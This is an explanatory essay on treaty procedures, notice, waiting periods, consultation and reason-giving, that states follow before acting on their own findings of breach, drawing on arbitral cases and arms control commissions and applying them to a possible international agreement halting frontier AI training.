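# Notice, consultation and reason-giving duties before states act on their own judgment under a treaty

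## What do notice, consultation and reasons add when a state judges for itself?

Notice, consultation and reason-giving duties are procedural rules that treaties attach to a state's own decisions. They matter where a treaty lets each party decide for itself whether a condition holds, such as whether a neighbour has broken the rules or whether an emergency excuses its own failure to follow them. A decision of this kind, made without a ruling by anyone else, is called a unilateral determination. The duties govern whom the state tells, how long it waits, whether it talks to the other side and what explanation it gives, but the state still makes the decision. They appear in agreements on shared rivers, arms control treaties and trade agreements.

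### Why the first judgment belongs to the state

No court has automatic authority over every dispute between states. When two governments disagree about what a treaty allows, each starts from its own reading, and the law largely permits this.

The Arbitral Tribunal in *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957) gave a classic statement of the position that each state judges for itself. France wanted to dam Lake Lanoux, in the Pyrenees, and use its water for electricity before returning an equal amount to a river that runs into Spain. An 1866 agreement obliged France to give notice of works that might change such a river, and Spain argued that this implied a further duty to get its agreement. The tribunal disagreed. It held that each state evaluates the facts and the rules for itself, "in a reasonable manner and in good faith", and answers afterwards if it has exceeded its rights. A requirement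 of prior agreement would give the other state a veto. The tribunal reasoned that Spain's position, taken to its conclusion, would either paralyse governments whenever a dispute arose or send every dispute to a third party, and that states in practice accepted neither.

In the *Air Services Agreement Case* (1978), a dispute between France and the United States over flights to Paris, the Arbitral Tribunal put it more generally: unless a treaty provides otherwise, "each State establishes for itself its legal situation vis-à-vis other States". The International Law Commission (2001), the United Nations body that drafts and codifies legal rules, warned against reading too much into that sentence. The Commission was discussing countermeasures, which are acts that would normally breach a state's obligations but that the state takes in response to another's breach. A state that takes countermeasures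 on its own assessment does so at its own risk, because a sincere belief that the other side broke the rules is no defence if it did not.

Governments also have a political reason to keep the power to judge first. Eichberger (2024), in *Self-judgment in international law*, describes this power as a "safety valve" that lets states step outside a commitment when pressure at home grows too high. The drawback is that a state can use it whenever it likes.

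### From self-judgment to delegated authority

Treaties differ in how much of the decision they leave to the state, and those with self-judging clauses are among those that leave the most. Schill (2011), in *Self-Judging Clauses in International Dispute Settlement*, defines such a clause as a provision that lets states escape an obligation on the basis of unilateral considerations. These clauses usually contain a phrase such as "which it considers necessary", as the security exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade does. *Self-Judging Security Exception Clause as a Kind of Carte Blanche* (2022) counts 148 investment agreements since 2005 with self-judging security exceptions.

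The wording of a security clause affects how far a court can review a state's judgment. In its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice interpreted a treaty that allowed "necessary" security measures, rather than measures a state "considers" necessary. Eichberger recounts that the Court took the omission of "considers" to mean that it could decide for itself whether the measures were necessary. Courts have since begun to check whether states invoke even openly self-judging clauses in good faith, and some governments have responded by drafting clauses meant to exclude that check too.

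Delegated authority is at the other end, where a body other than the acting state makes the binding decision. The International Law Commission gives the example of the World Trade Organization, where a member may retaliate only after the breach has been proven and the retaliation authorized. Authority can also move partway through a dispute. The Air Services Arbitral Tribunal thought that a state loses its right to start countermeasures once a court or tribunal can order interim protection, at least as far as that protection reaches.

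A treaty can let a state judge a question for itself and still impose procedural duties on how the state reaches its answer or acts on it.

### The duties and their limits

The *1997 Convention on the Law of the Non-Navigational Uses of International Watercourses*, reproduced by the Centre for International Law, contains examples of all the main duties. The United Nations adopted it in 1997 for rivers and lakes that cross borders. Its central case is a state that plans works, such as a dam, which may significantly harm a neighbour.

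| Term | Meaning | Example from the Watercourses Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Notice duty | An obligation to tell the other parties of a concern or an intended act, before or soon after acting | The planning state informs its neighbour before building and hands over the technical data it has |
| Waiting period, or cooling-off period | A fixed time between notice and the date on which the act may take effect | The neighbour gets six months to study the plan, and six more if the study is unusually difficult |
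| Standstill | A rule that one or both sides must refrain from the disputed activity, or from retaliation, while the procedure runs | The planning state may not build during the reply period unless the neighbour consents |
| Consultation duty | An obligation to discuss the matter in good faith, without needing the other side's consent | If the neighbour objects, the two states talk, and each pays reasonable regard to the other's interests |
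| Reason-giving duty | An obligation to state the facts and legal grounds for a decision, in public or to a limited audience | A neighbour that finds the plan unlawful attaches a documented explanation |
| Urgency exception | A clause that lets a state act first and notify or explain afterwards | A state builds at once to protect public safety, then declares the urgency and shares its data without delay |

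None of these duties takes the final decision away from the state. The standstill comes closest, because it lets the neighbour block the dam for six months. If the neighbour uses every extension and then asks for a further standstill during consultations, the total delay is about eighteen months. The planning state may then build over the neighbour's objection, but it remains answerable under the convention's rules on fair use and serious harm. If the neighbour never replies, the state may go ahead at the end of the reply period.

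A state could avoid these duties by deciding that its dam will harm nobody and that it therefore owes no notice. The Watercourses Convention partly prevents this. The neighbour may demand notice and explain its grounds, and a planning state that still refuses must give documented reasons and, on request, consult. The *Lake Lanoux* tribunal had earlier been firmer, holding that France's assurance that its works would do no harm did not release France from the duty to notify.

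Consultation also has some legal content, but a government can meet its requirements and still do what it intended. The Arbitral Tribunal in the *Lake Lanoux* case listed conduct that could attract sanctions, including breaking off talks without justification, delaying abnormally and systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals or interests.

Two further limits are especially relevant to security treaties. First, the Watercourses Convention does not require a state to hand over information vital to its defence, although the state must cooperate in good faith to share what it can. Second, notice can defeat the purpose of the act. The International Law Commission gives the example of a wrongdoing state that, once warned, withdraws its assets from banks in the injured state. The Commission's draft rules therefore allow urgent measures, such as a temporary asset freeze, before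 any notification.

### How a duty without a veto could still change the outcome

These duties could work by delaying the act, revealing information, involving other people, or leaving a record that someone can test later. The air services dispute shows all four to some degree.

Notice, consultation and reasons can add delay. In the spring of 1978 Pan American Airlines flew passengers from the American west coast to London, moved them to a smaller aircraft and went on to Paris. France considered the change of aircraft a breach of a 1946 agreement. The Arbitral Tribunal's case history records that on 3 May France refused to let the passengers disembark. The United States offered arbitration the next day. On 9 May the United States took the first steps against French airlines under its own regulations, and on 31 May it ordered a ban on their flights from Paris to the west coast via Montreal.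 In July the two governments signed an arbitration agreement, and the ban never took effect.

The weeks between the order and its effective date gave the parties time to settle, but it is hard to credit the delay alone for the settlement. France had accepted arbitration in principle on 13 May, after the American procedure had begun but before the order, so the threat of action may have led to the settlement. Better evidence that delay helps would be a set of cases in which states that had to wait dropped or narrowed their announced acts more often than states that did not. Evidence that most states act on the first permitted day, or use the wait to prepare, would suggest that delay does not help.

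Consultation can quickly give a state new information. In 1978 the Arbitral Tribunal found great uncertainty about what each side wanted, of a kind that breeds "suspicion, concern and misjudged reactions". Pan American had asked for a change of service in 1977, and France's refusal apparently did not lead to the consultation that the agreement would normally have called for. The parties do not appear to have discussed the point of principle in more than thirty years. The tribunal thought that a temporary approval might have met the airline's later, smaller request. Talks might plausibly have led to that solution, but nobody can show that they would have. A case in which an explanation or a document changed the accusing state's view would be evidence that consultation informs states. Talks that end with both sides repeating their opening positions are evidence against this, as are cases in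 which the accused state uses the warning to hide what it was doing.

A procedure also exposes a decision to more people. Somebody has to draft the notice, lawyers have to find grounds for it, and allies or legislators may hear of the plan while they can still object. But involving more people does not guarantee that anyone will question the decision. One American order against the French airlines went to the President, who had ten days to stay or disapprove it. He did neither, and the State and Transportation departments supported the measures. If a small group settles the matter before anyone drafts the notice, the duty adds only paperwork. Evidence that it did more would be a memoir, file or inquiry showing that an official or ally outside that group changed the decision.

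The record these duties create matters most when others later review what the state did. When the Arbitral Tribunal had to judge whether the American response was proportionate, neither government had supplied enough evidence to settle the question, so the tribunal relied on "a very approximative appreciation". Paul Reuter, one of the three arbitrators, recorded serious doubts. A duty to set out facts and grounds at the time might have given the arbitrators more information. The case for such duties would be stronger if courts, parliaments or other treaty parties later held governments to the reasons they had given, and stronger still if governments acted differently because they expected this. It would be weaker if the reasons were too vague to test, or if nobody had a chance to test them under the treaty.

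All of this evidence is hard to interpret because the governments most likely to consult are calm and unsure of their facts, and they would probably have acted with restraint anyway. Moderate outcomes after careful procedures are therefore weak evidence that the procedures caused the moderation. The informative cases are those in which a government was in a hurry and still complied with the duty.

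### Three findings that an AI halt would invite

An AI halt agreement is a possible treaty under which states stop or cap the training of the most capable AI systems. Drafts include *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which combines a ban on large-scale training with limits on research. During training, chips process huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the numbers inside an AI system to improve its output. A training run is one such process from start to finish. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as a multiplication, and the total used in training is a common measure of a run's size. The largest runs take more than 10^25 FLOPs, a one followed by 25 zeros. Under the kind of halt that *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers, companies could keep offering the AI models that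 people already use.

A treaty can set its limit in FLOP, which inspectors could in principle estimate from the number of chips and the hours they ran. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, objects that better data and algorithms would let developers keep improving AI beneath such a cap. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, add that dangerous capabilities may come to need less computing power, which would allow more actors to break the agreement and make a fixed threshold ineffective. The alternative is a capability trigger, which depends on what a system can do, such as carrying out AI research without human help. This tracks the danger more closely, but somebody has to decide whether test results show the capability, and if the treaty names nobody, each state will decide for itself.

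Three different findings could follow, and a procedure that suits one may be wrong for another.

A state makes a halt claim when it asserts that the trigger has been reached and everyone must stop. The claim also binds the state that makes it, which discourages frivolous claims, although a state that is behind in the race may be glad to freeze everyone in place. If the claim is right, dangerous training continues during consultation. A standstill on the largest runs during the talks would remove that risk, but it would let any party stop everyone's work for the length of the procedure just by making the claim. Finke describes proposals in which the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and one of them can halt development by withholding its key. Under that design, a state could halt development as soon as it made the claim, unless the treaty required notice before a key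 was withheld.

A state that concludes "You are violating, so I may act against you" may take enforcement action against the alleged violator, ranging from sanctions to sabotage or force. If the judgment is wrong, the accused state suffers the harm, and some of these acts cannot be undone. The International Law Commission's rules on countermeasures exclude force and call for measures that are as reversible as possible. The argument for waiting and giving reasons is strong when the planned act is destructive, and weaker when it is a sanction that a government can lift the next day. But a guilty state can use the warning to move its chips.

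Resuming training in response to another state's alleged violation looks milder, because the accuser only sets aside its own promise. The Air Services Arbitral Tribunal accepted similar reasoning when it found that the American measures restored symmetry between the two sides. But a state that resumes training gains from its own accusation, which gives it a motive to believe the evidence. It also keeps what it learned from the training run even if it later stops. And it breaks its promise to every other party, including those it accuses of nothing. Under the International Law Commission's rules, a countermeasure against one state does not excuse a breach towards another.

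A waiting period is also most dangerous to the accuser here, because if the accusation is true, the violator keeps training while the accuser does not. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models such a pause and finds that as computing power grows, a secret advance reaches the frozen frontier sooner, leaving less time to respond. A thirty-day wait that would do little harm when states sign the agreement could do much more two years later.

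## What does general international law require before a state acts on its own finding?

If an AI halt agreement sets no waiting period of its own, the default rules of general international law apply, and they depend on how the accusing state describes its act. A government that resumes training after a rival's violation can say that it is suspending the treaty, in which case it must follow the law of treaties and normally wait at least three months. It can instead say that the treaty still stands and that it is withholding performance as a countermeasure. It must then make a demand, give notice and offer to talk, but no rule sets how long it must wait. Other rules govern withdrawal under a clause in the treaty itself, and force in self-defence, which a state must report to the United Nations Security Council.

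### Suspending or ending the treaty

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets general rules for how states make, interpret and get out of treaties. Articles 65 to 67 set out the procedure for a state that wants to end, leave or suspend a treaty on one of the convention's grounds, such as a serious breach by another party or a fundamental change of circumstances.

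1. The state notifies the other parties in writing. The notice names the measure it proposes and the reasons for it.
2. The other parties have at least three months from receipt to object, "except in cases of special urgency".
3. If nobody objects, the state may carry out the measure by sending the others a formal instrument. If someone other than the head of state, head of government or foreign minister signs it, they may ask for proof of authority.
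4. If any party objects, the parties must look for a settlement by the peaceful means that the United Nations Charter lists, which range from negotiation to a court ruling.
5. If they find none within twelve months, any party to the dispute can usually start conciliation, in which a commission hears both sides and reports. The report binds nobody.

An accused state would presumably always object, since it loses nothing by doing so. The objection starts talks that can last a year before conciliation begins. The articles do not specify what the accusing state may do if conciliation also fails. Presumably it judges the matter again and acts at its own risk.

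Under the convention, a state that has not given notice can still do so in answer to a party that demands performance or alleges a violation.

The slow procedure does give the accuser wider legal protection. A countermeasure excuses the accuser only towards the violator, whereas Article 60 of the convention has a special rule for treaties in which a material breach by one party "radically changes the position of every party". Any party other than the violator may then suspend the treaty with respect to itself. An AI halt, in which each state holds back only because the others do, would probably qualify. The breach must be material, though, which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. A late report on chip numbers probably would not count.

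The United States has signed the Vienna Convention but never ratified it, so it matters how much of this procedure is also customary law, which binds states through their general practice whether or not they have joined a treaty. The International Court of Justice's *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997) gives a qualified answer, because the Court used a point on which the two governments in the case agreed. Both accepted that Articles 65 to 67 "at least generally reflect customary international law" and contain procedural principles based on good faith. The Court then quoted its own earlier opinion that the proper length of notice and consultation varies with the case.

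A year later, however, the European Court of Justice held in *Racke* that the specific procedural requirements of Article 65 are not customary law. A German wine importer had challenged the European Community's suspension of trade concessions to Yugoslavia. The two rulings are compatible if custom requires a state to give notice and deal with the other side in good faith, but not to wait three months.

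### Six days' notice on the Danube

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989, citing risks to the environment and to Budapest's water supply. Czechoslovakia then designed Variant C, a substitute on its own territory that would send most of the river through a bypass canal.

Hungary warned of termination almost three months before it gave notice. On 26 February 1992 its prime minister said that Hungary would have to terminate the treaty unless work stopped. In March the Hungarian parliament set a deadline of 30 April. The European Commission offered in April to chair a committee of experts, on condition that neither government took steps that would prejudice the result. Czechoslovakia welcomed the committee but refused to stop building, and pointed out that it would not dam the river until 31 October. On 19 May Hungary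 announced that the treaty would end on 25 May.

The International Court of Justice called the termination premature and held by 11 votes to 4 that the notice had not ended the treaty (The Slovak Spectator, 1997). Its main reason was that Czechoslovakia had not yet breached the treaty when Hungary gave notice in May 1992. The breach came only in October, when Czechoslovakia diverted the Danube. The Court treated its earlier work as preparation, because the work was on Czechoslovakia's own territory and could still have been abandoned.

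The Court mentioned the six days' notice only to observe that Hungary had suffered no injury from Czechoslovakia's acts either when it gave notice or when the termination was to take effect. It did not say whether six days would have been enough if the breach had been real, or how much notice would have been. Longer notice would not have helped Hungary anyway, because the Court also held that Hungary had prejudiced its right to terminate by breaking the treaty first.

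Under an AI halt agreement, a party that fills a data centre with chips has not necessarily violated a ban on large training runs. Another party that terminates the agreement at that point repeats Hungary's mistake of terminating before a breach has occurred. If the parties want to be able to respond earlier, they have to prohibit some of the preparation too.

The case also shows how talks can fail when the parties have not agreed on a standstill. Hungary insisted that construction stop before any joint environmental study, because continued work would prejudice the outcome. Czechoslovakia was willing to study and negotiate but would not stop building, and the work continued. Each could say that it was ready to talk, and the Court found too little evidence that Czechoslovakia had consistently refused to consult.

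### Countermeasures: a demand, a notice and an offer

Countermeasures are meant to bring the other state back into compliance, not to punish it. Under Article 52 of *Countermeasures*, a chapter of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, the injured state must first call on the other to stop the wrongful act and make reparation. It must also notify the other state of its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate.

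A state can take these steps quickly. The Commission says the demand and the notice may come close together "or even at the same time", so one letter could contain both, along with the offer of talks. The Commission also wants the accused state to have some opportunity to respond. A government that acted an hour after sending the letter would have trouble showing that it had given the other state that opportunity.

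Article 52 also requires the injured state to suspend its countermeasures once the wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can bind both sides, unless the other side obstructs the proceedings. The tribunal must already exist, and setting one up can take months when the parties have to appoint its members. A case before the Security Council does not count, because the Commission excludes political bodies.

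The Commission's articles are not a treaty, and some of Article 52's requirements have more support than others. The demand has the most support. The Commission thinks that it reflects general practice, and notes that both the air services tribunal and the International Court of Justice stressed it. The Commission makes no such claim in its commentary for the notice of the decision or the offer to negotiate.

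A measure can be unlawful even if the state follows the procedure. In the Danube case, Slovakia argued that Variant C, the diversion of the river, could count as a countermeasure against Hungary's abandonment of the project. The International Court of Justice agreed that Hungary had acted wrongfully and that Czechoslovakia had asked it many times to resume work. But the Court rejected the diversion as disproportionate because it took between 80 and 90 per cent of the water of a shared boundary river.

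### Why the duty to talk does not oblige a state to wait

France and the United States had promised to consult each other about air services, both regularly and when a dispute arose. The 1978 tribunal therefore had to consider whether those promises barred the United States from acting against French airlines while the two governments were still talking. It refused to ban countermeasures during negotiations, saying it did not believe such a rule was possible "in the present state of international relations". It did find it "tempting" to say that negotiating states must not make the dispute worse, and it recognized that countermeasures could lead to escalation. It wanted them to be a bet on the other side's wisdom rather than its weakness. *Air Services Arbitration France v. US* (2016), an excerpt from the Institute for International Law and Justice (IILJ) at New York University, contains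 the key passage.

The tribunal reasoned that the American measures could speed up a settlement because they came with an offer of arbitration. It also reasoned that states would be slower to agree to arbitration if agreeing ended their right to act before any tribunal could protect them. But a state that acts in this interval must do everything in its power to speed up the arbitration.

Another reason not to ban action during talks is that a ban favours whichever side already has what it wants, though the tribunal did not put it in these terms. France had stopped the disputed flights and could have taken its time negotiating. A state that was secretly training an AI system would have the same advantage while its accuser kept to the halt.

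The permission has the drawback of also giving legal support to governments that like to threaten. In 1979 the US Senate Commerce Committee cited the award when it explained a provision on retaliation against foreign restrictions on airlines, and called an effective power to retaliate a persuasive deterrent.

The Arbitral Tribunal's *Lake Lanoux Arbitration (France v. Spain)* (1957) has the fullest account of what consultation requires, given that it neither freezes the dispute nor gives the other side a veto. The tribunal held that France had to consider every interest that the works might affect, including interests that no legal right protected, and to satisfy them as far as its own interests allowed. Simply taking note of Spanish complaints was not enough. France also had to show that it was genuinely trying to reconcile the two sides' interests. A court can examine whether a state has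 met this duty of conduct only if the state leaves some record of what it considered and why it said no.

France left evidence of this kind. The Arbitral Tribunal recounts that in May 1953 France planned to return only as much water as Spanish users actually needed, and to pay compensation. Spain asked it not to start work before a joint commission of engineers had met. France answered that it had no duty to suspend the works, but assured Spain that it had not started any and was not about to. By January 1954 France had changed the plan and intended to return all the water. Spain's objections may have contributed to the change, although Électricité de France, the company that was to build the scheme, had already proposed full return in 1950.

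Spain was still not satisfied, and in November 1955 the two sides set up another joint commission. This time France said it would resume its freedom of action, within the limits of its rights, if the commission reached no conclusion within three months. The tribunal did not fault France for this, so drafters can cite the case in support of a time limit on talks. However, France and Spain had by then been discussing the lake, with long interruptions, since 1917. A three-month limit at the start of a dispute might look less like good faith.

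Although Spain lost the case, the settlement that followed the award gave it most of what it needed. The *Agreement Between the Government of the French Republic and the Spanish Government*, reproduced by the International Water Law Project, obliges Électricité de France to return as much water as it diverts.

### What a state loses by skipping the steps

A state that terminates or suspends a treaty without a valid basis remains bound by it, and any later act contrary to the treaty is a breach for which the state may owe compensation. Hungary tried to terminate a 1977 treaty, but according to the International Court of Justice's press release on *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), the treaty stayed in force, and Hungary and Slovakia each had to compensate the other for the damage it had caused. The Court also told them to negotiate and, unless they agreed otherwise, to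 run the dam on Slovak territory jointly.

But the judgment came more than five years after Hungary's notice, and Czechoslovakia had dammed the river in the meantime. Slovakia also lost on the diversion, yet still had a working dam to bargain over. After a similar delay, a ruling on an AI halt would be almost useless for stopping anyone, although it could still settle who owes what.

It is also unclear what consequences a failure to give notice has by itself. In the Danube case, Hungary had no breach to rely on. In the air services case, the United States had offered arbitration before it acted, and at Lake Lanoux, France had consulted at length. None of the three cases involved a state that made a sound accusation and responded proportionately but failed to warn the other side.

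State practice suggests that governments do not fear the consequences much. The United Nations edition of the Commission's articles describes several occasions on which states reacted to serious wrongs that had not injured them directly, and ignored notice periods they had agreed to:

- After Poland imposed martial law in December 1981, the United States and other Western countries suspended the landing rights of Polish and Soviet airlines at once, disregarding the suspension procedures in the treaties.
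- In 1986 the United States did the same to South Africa's airline, contrary to a 1947 agreement.
- In 1991 the members of the European Community suspended a cooperation agreement with Yugoslavia that allowed only denunciation on six months' notice.
- In 1998, during the Kosovo crisis, Britain was at first prepared to give Yugoslavia the year's notice that their aviation agreement required. It then stopped the flights immediately, on the ground that President Milosevic had "forfeited the right of his Government to insist upon the 12 months notice".

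Yugoslavia protested that the flight bans were unlawful. The Commission mentions no penalty for any of the governments that skipped the notice, and the wine importer who challenged the 1991 suspension in court lost. These cases show that a government with a strong moral case and a weaker opponent may regard a notice clause as optional. The British case shows this most clearly, because officials had doubts about the ban's legitimacy and were ready to wait, then changed course. The cases do not show how often states ignore notice periods, because the Commission collected them to illustrate a different point and governments that waited would not appear among them.

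None of the justifications the Commission records for these acts relied on urgency. Britain argued that Yugoslavia had forfeited its rights, the European Community pointed to changed circumstances, and the United States wanted to encourage reform in South Africa. Little practice therefore shows how far the urgency exceptions extend, so most of the answer has to come from their wording.

Under the Vienna Convention, special urgency shortens only the time for objections. The state must still give notice and reasons, and the other parties may still object. The convention does not define "special urgency" or specify who decides whether it exists, so the acting state initially decides.

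The exception in Article 52 goes further and lets a state act before giving notice or offering to negotiate, if the measure is urgent and necessary to preserve its rights. The state must still demand compliance first. The International Law Commission counts the right to take countermeasures among those rights. On a broad reading, the exception would therefore cover almost any measure that a warning would make less effective. The Commission's examples, such as the temporary asset freeze, are narrower. A state that held back a shipment of chips for a few weeks, for fear that the buyer would otherwise hide them, could argue that its measure was similar. A state that resumed its own training without notice would find that harder to argue, because a warning would not have made the training less effective.

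## How have arms control commissions dealt with suspected violations?

General international law leaves governments to arrange their own talks, but some arms control treaties set up a consultative commission, a standing body where the parties can raise questions about each other's compliance. It usually works in private and by consensus. American and Soviet officials used one to resolve most of the suspicions they brought to it in the 1970s, but they could not settle a much clearer violation there in the 1980s. Later procedures have mostly done worse, because a government that does not want to resolve a question can stay away or respond with questions of its own.

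### How the American and Soviet commission worked

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to oversee the first agreements from their Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). These included the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against long-range missiles, and the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of launchers for such missiles. Each side checked the other's compliance mainly with satellites and other remote sensors, which left gaps in what it knew. For example, a photograph can show a new underground silo but not what the silo is for.

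The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the record of a secret hearing that the committee later published, describes the procedure. Each government appointed a commissioner, a deputy and as many advisers as it wanted, and the two teams met in Geneva at least twice a year. Either commissioner could raise any matter within the commission's remit, at a session or in writing between sessions. A government could also propose an extra session, as the United States did in early 1975. Neither side had to hand over information. The commission could decide nothing unless both sides agreed, so it had no way to rule that one of them had broken a treaty, and a government that was dissatisfied with the other's answer still had to judge for itself.

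The proceedings were private, and neither commissioner could publish them without the other's consent. Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner from 1973 to 1976, told senators that this rule did not stop his government from releasing results. He still favoured privacy during talks because it let the two sides resolve an ambiguous situation before outsiders concluded that there had been a violation and that the agreements were collapsing. The Soviets complained about American press stories that appeared just before the 1975 session, and again when the United States published a paper on compliance in 1978.

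An American commissioner could not raise a suspicion on his own initiative. An interagency group first reviewed the intelligence, and the President decided whether to take the matter to the Soviets. This screening prevented at least one mistaken accusation. In 1975, American analysts investigated signs that the Soviet Union had blinded US satellites with something like a laser, and found that the cause was large fires along broken gas pipelines. The United States never raised the matter, though several press reports treated it as a Soviet violation.

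### What the talks settled in the 1970s

Graybeal thought only one of the Soviet complaints was legitimate, the one about covers over American missile silos. The Interim Agreement banned deliberate concealment that interfered with satellite checks. From 1973, crews working on Minuteman silos put up weather shelters of about 2,700 square feet, where earlier shelters had covered 700 at most. Between four and twelve stood at any time. The Soviets objected that the shelters could count as deliberate concealment. The United States denied this, but work in the commission led it to cut their size by almost half in early 1977. The Soviets were not satisfied and raised the issue again in November 1978, in the SALT II negotiations. Those negotiations led the United States to stop using the shelters in May 1979.

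A State Department paper that the committee printed with the hearing covers the other cases, including these:

| Suspicion | Who raised it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| New Soviet silos, found in 1973, might hold banned missile launchers | United States | The Soviets said the silos were launch-control posts. Further intelligence supported this, and the United States closed the matter in early 1977 |
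| An air defence radar seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles in 1973 and 1974, perhaps as a test of missile defence | United States | The Soviets denied it. A short time later the activity stopped |
| A large net covered a Soviet test silo in early 1977 | United States | The Soviets said the agreement did not apply, then removed the net |
| The United States might not have fully dismantled a missile defence site in Montana | Soviet Union | The Americans showed photographs from before and after |
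| New American early-warning radars might support a national missile defence | Soviet Union | The Americans supplied technical information, and the Soviets took note |

Several of these disputes ended without agreement on who had been right. The Soviets removed the net and the Americans shrank the shelters, but each side insisted that it had been within its rights. It probably helped that the commission could not issue rulings, since a government could change what it was doing without admitting a violation. It also helped that the accuser could check the other side's account. The Americans closed the case of the new silos only after their own intelligence confirmed what the Soviets had said.

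The commission could not resolve one American complaint, which concerned the size of a Soviet missile. In 1972 the two sides had failed to agree on what counted as a "heavy" missile, so the United States announced its own definition, which the Soviets never accepted. When the Soviets deployed a missile that was too big under the American definition, the commissioners had no shared rule to apply, and they left the problem to the SALT II negotiators. An AI halt agreement with a vaguely worded capability trigger would lead to the same sort of dispute in its commission.

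This record comes from people with a stake in it. Graybeal and the other witness had both led the American side of the commission, and the Carter administration wanted the Senate to approve SALT II. But much of what they described, such as a net coming off a silo, was the kind of thing American satellites could see.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because a large radar further inland could help to guide missile defences. In July 1983 the United States detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. According to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, the American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, told his Soviet counterpart that the radar broke the treaty. The Soviets answered that it was for tracking objects in space, and the treaty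 permitted large radars for that purpose. A classified American analysis concluded that the radar could not track space launches.

At least one Soviet official agreed with the Americans. Katayev (1986) wrote in an internal note of 24 December that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inland. He added that the Soviets had given the Americans many explanations about space tracking and that the Americans disputed them.

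The Soviet public position did not change for years. In July 1988 Viktor Karpov, the Foreign Ministry's chief arms control expert, offered to dismantle the radar station if the United States promised to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, but he still denied that the station was a violation (*Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*, Los Angeles Times). Karpov said that construction had stopped the previous October, in 1987. A later story in the same newspaper dates the halt to October 1988, which cannot be right if Karpov was already describing it in July.

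The Soviet Union admitted the violation in October 1989, more than six years after the first complaint. Its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, said that the radar station "constituted an open violation of ABM", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

The commission seems to have had little to do with the Soviet concession on the Krasnoyarsk radar. By then the dispute had moved up to ministers. The US State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a memorandum to Secretary of State George Shultz, discusses ways for the Soviets to dismantle the radar, salvage some of their investment and receive a joint statement on the treaty in return. The United States had also demanded that the radar come down before the two sides concluded a new treaty on strategic weapons, which gave the Soviets a reason to concede. Shevardnadze presented the admission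 of the violation as proof of a new foreign policy of acknowledging mistakes.

### Why the radar was harder to settle

Many in the Reagan administration wanted to scrap the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC). Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, told the Los Angeles Times that the SCC was "a technical forum to deal with ambiguities," but that "the problem is violations" (*Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*).

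Perle's distinction is useful in hindsight, but governments usually have to start talking before they know which of the two they face. The Soviet explanation for the Krasnoyarsk radar resembled ones that had worked before. When the Soviets asked about an American radar on Shemya Island in Alaska, the Americans discussed its purpose with them and believed that this removed the concern. The State Department listed space tracking among that radar's uses. The Soviet explanation for Krasnoyarsk was false, and the Americans had enough evidence about the radar's position, direction and capabilities to reject it.

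Correcting the problem was also much harder. A government can take down a net in an afternoon, but Shevardnadze compared the Krasnoyarsk station to the Egyptian pyramids. Because Washington wanted the whole station destroyed, the Soviets could not quietly fix the problem while still denying it, as they had with the net. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* quotes an ambassador who thought the radar had become a matter of "face", with the Americans determined to extract an admission that the Soviets were determined not to make.

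Relations between the two governments had also changed. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* describes how the Reagan administration played down the commission between 1981 and 1985, while press reports of Soviet cheating made useful talks there harder. So the commission faced its hardest case when the American side had the least faith in it. A single case is not enough to separate these causes, but Katayev's note is evidence against the idea that friendlier and more private talks would have been enough. By the end of 1986 the two sides understood each other, but the Soviets did not want to give up the radar and kept building it for about four years after the Americans first complained.

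### What happened when Russia stopped attending

Later treaties copied the arrangement. The 1987 INF Treaty on shorter-range missiles had a Special Verification Commission. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a Bilateral Consultative Commission.

New START inspections stopped during the pandemic, and Russia and the United States had been discussing how to restart them since mid-2021. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors from its sites, citing problems with its own access to American ones, as the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* recounts. This commission was due to discuss the matter in Cairo on 29 November. The day before, Russia told the United States that it was postponing the session, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Delay of Scheduled Meeting on New START Irresponsible* (2022).

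Russia's postponement of arms control talks at first looked like a short delay. The State Department said that Russia had promised to propose new dates but had given no reason, Lee reports in *U.S. says Russia abruptly postponed resumption of arms control talks*. Russia then refused to reschedule at all and, according to the Arms Control Association, blamed American rhetoric and actions over the war in Ukraine. The treaty limited any postponement to 45 days after the date originally requested, according to the Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*.

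On 31 January 2023 the State Department reported to Congress that it could not certify Russia's compliance with New START. The Arms Control Association (2023) reported that a White House official called the ban on inspections and the cancelled meeting a "clear violation". Russia rejected the finding on 8 February. Later that month President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, though Russia said it would keep to the limits on weapons.

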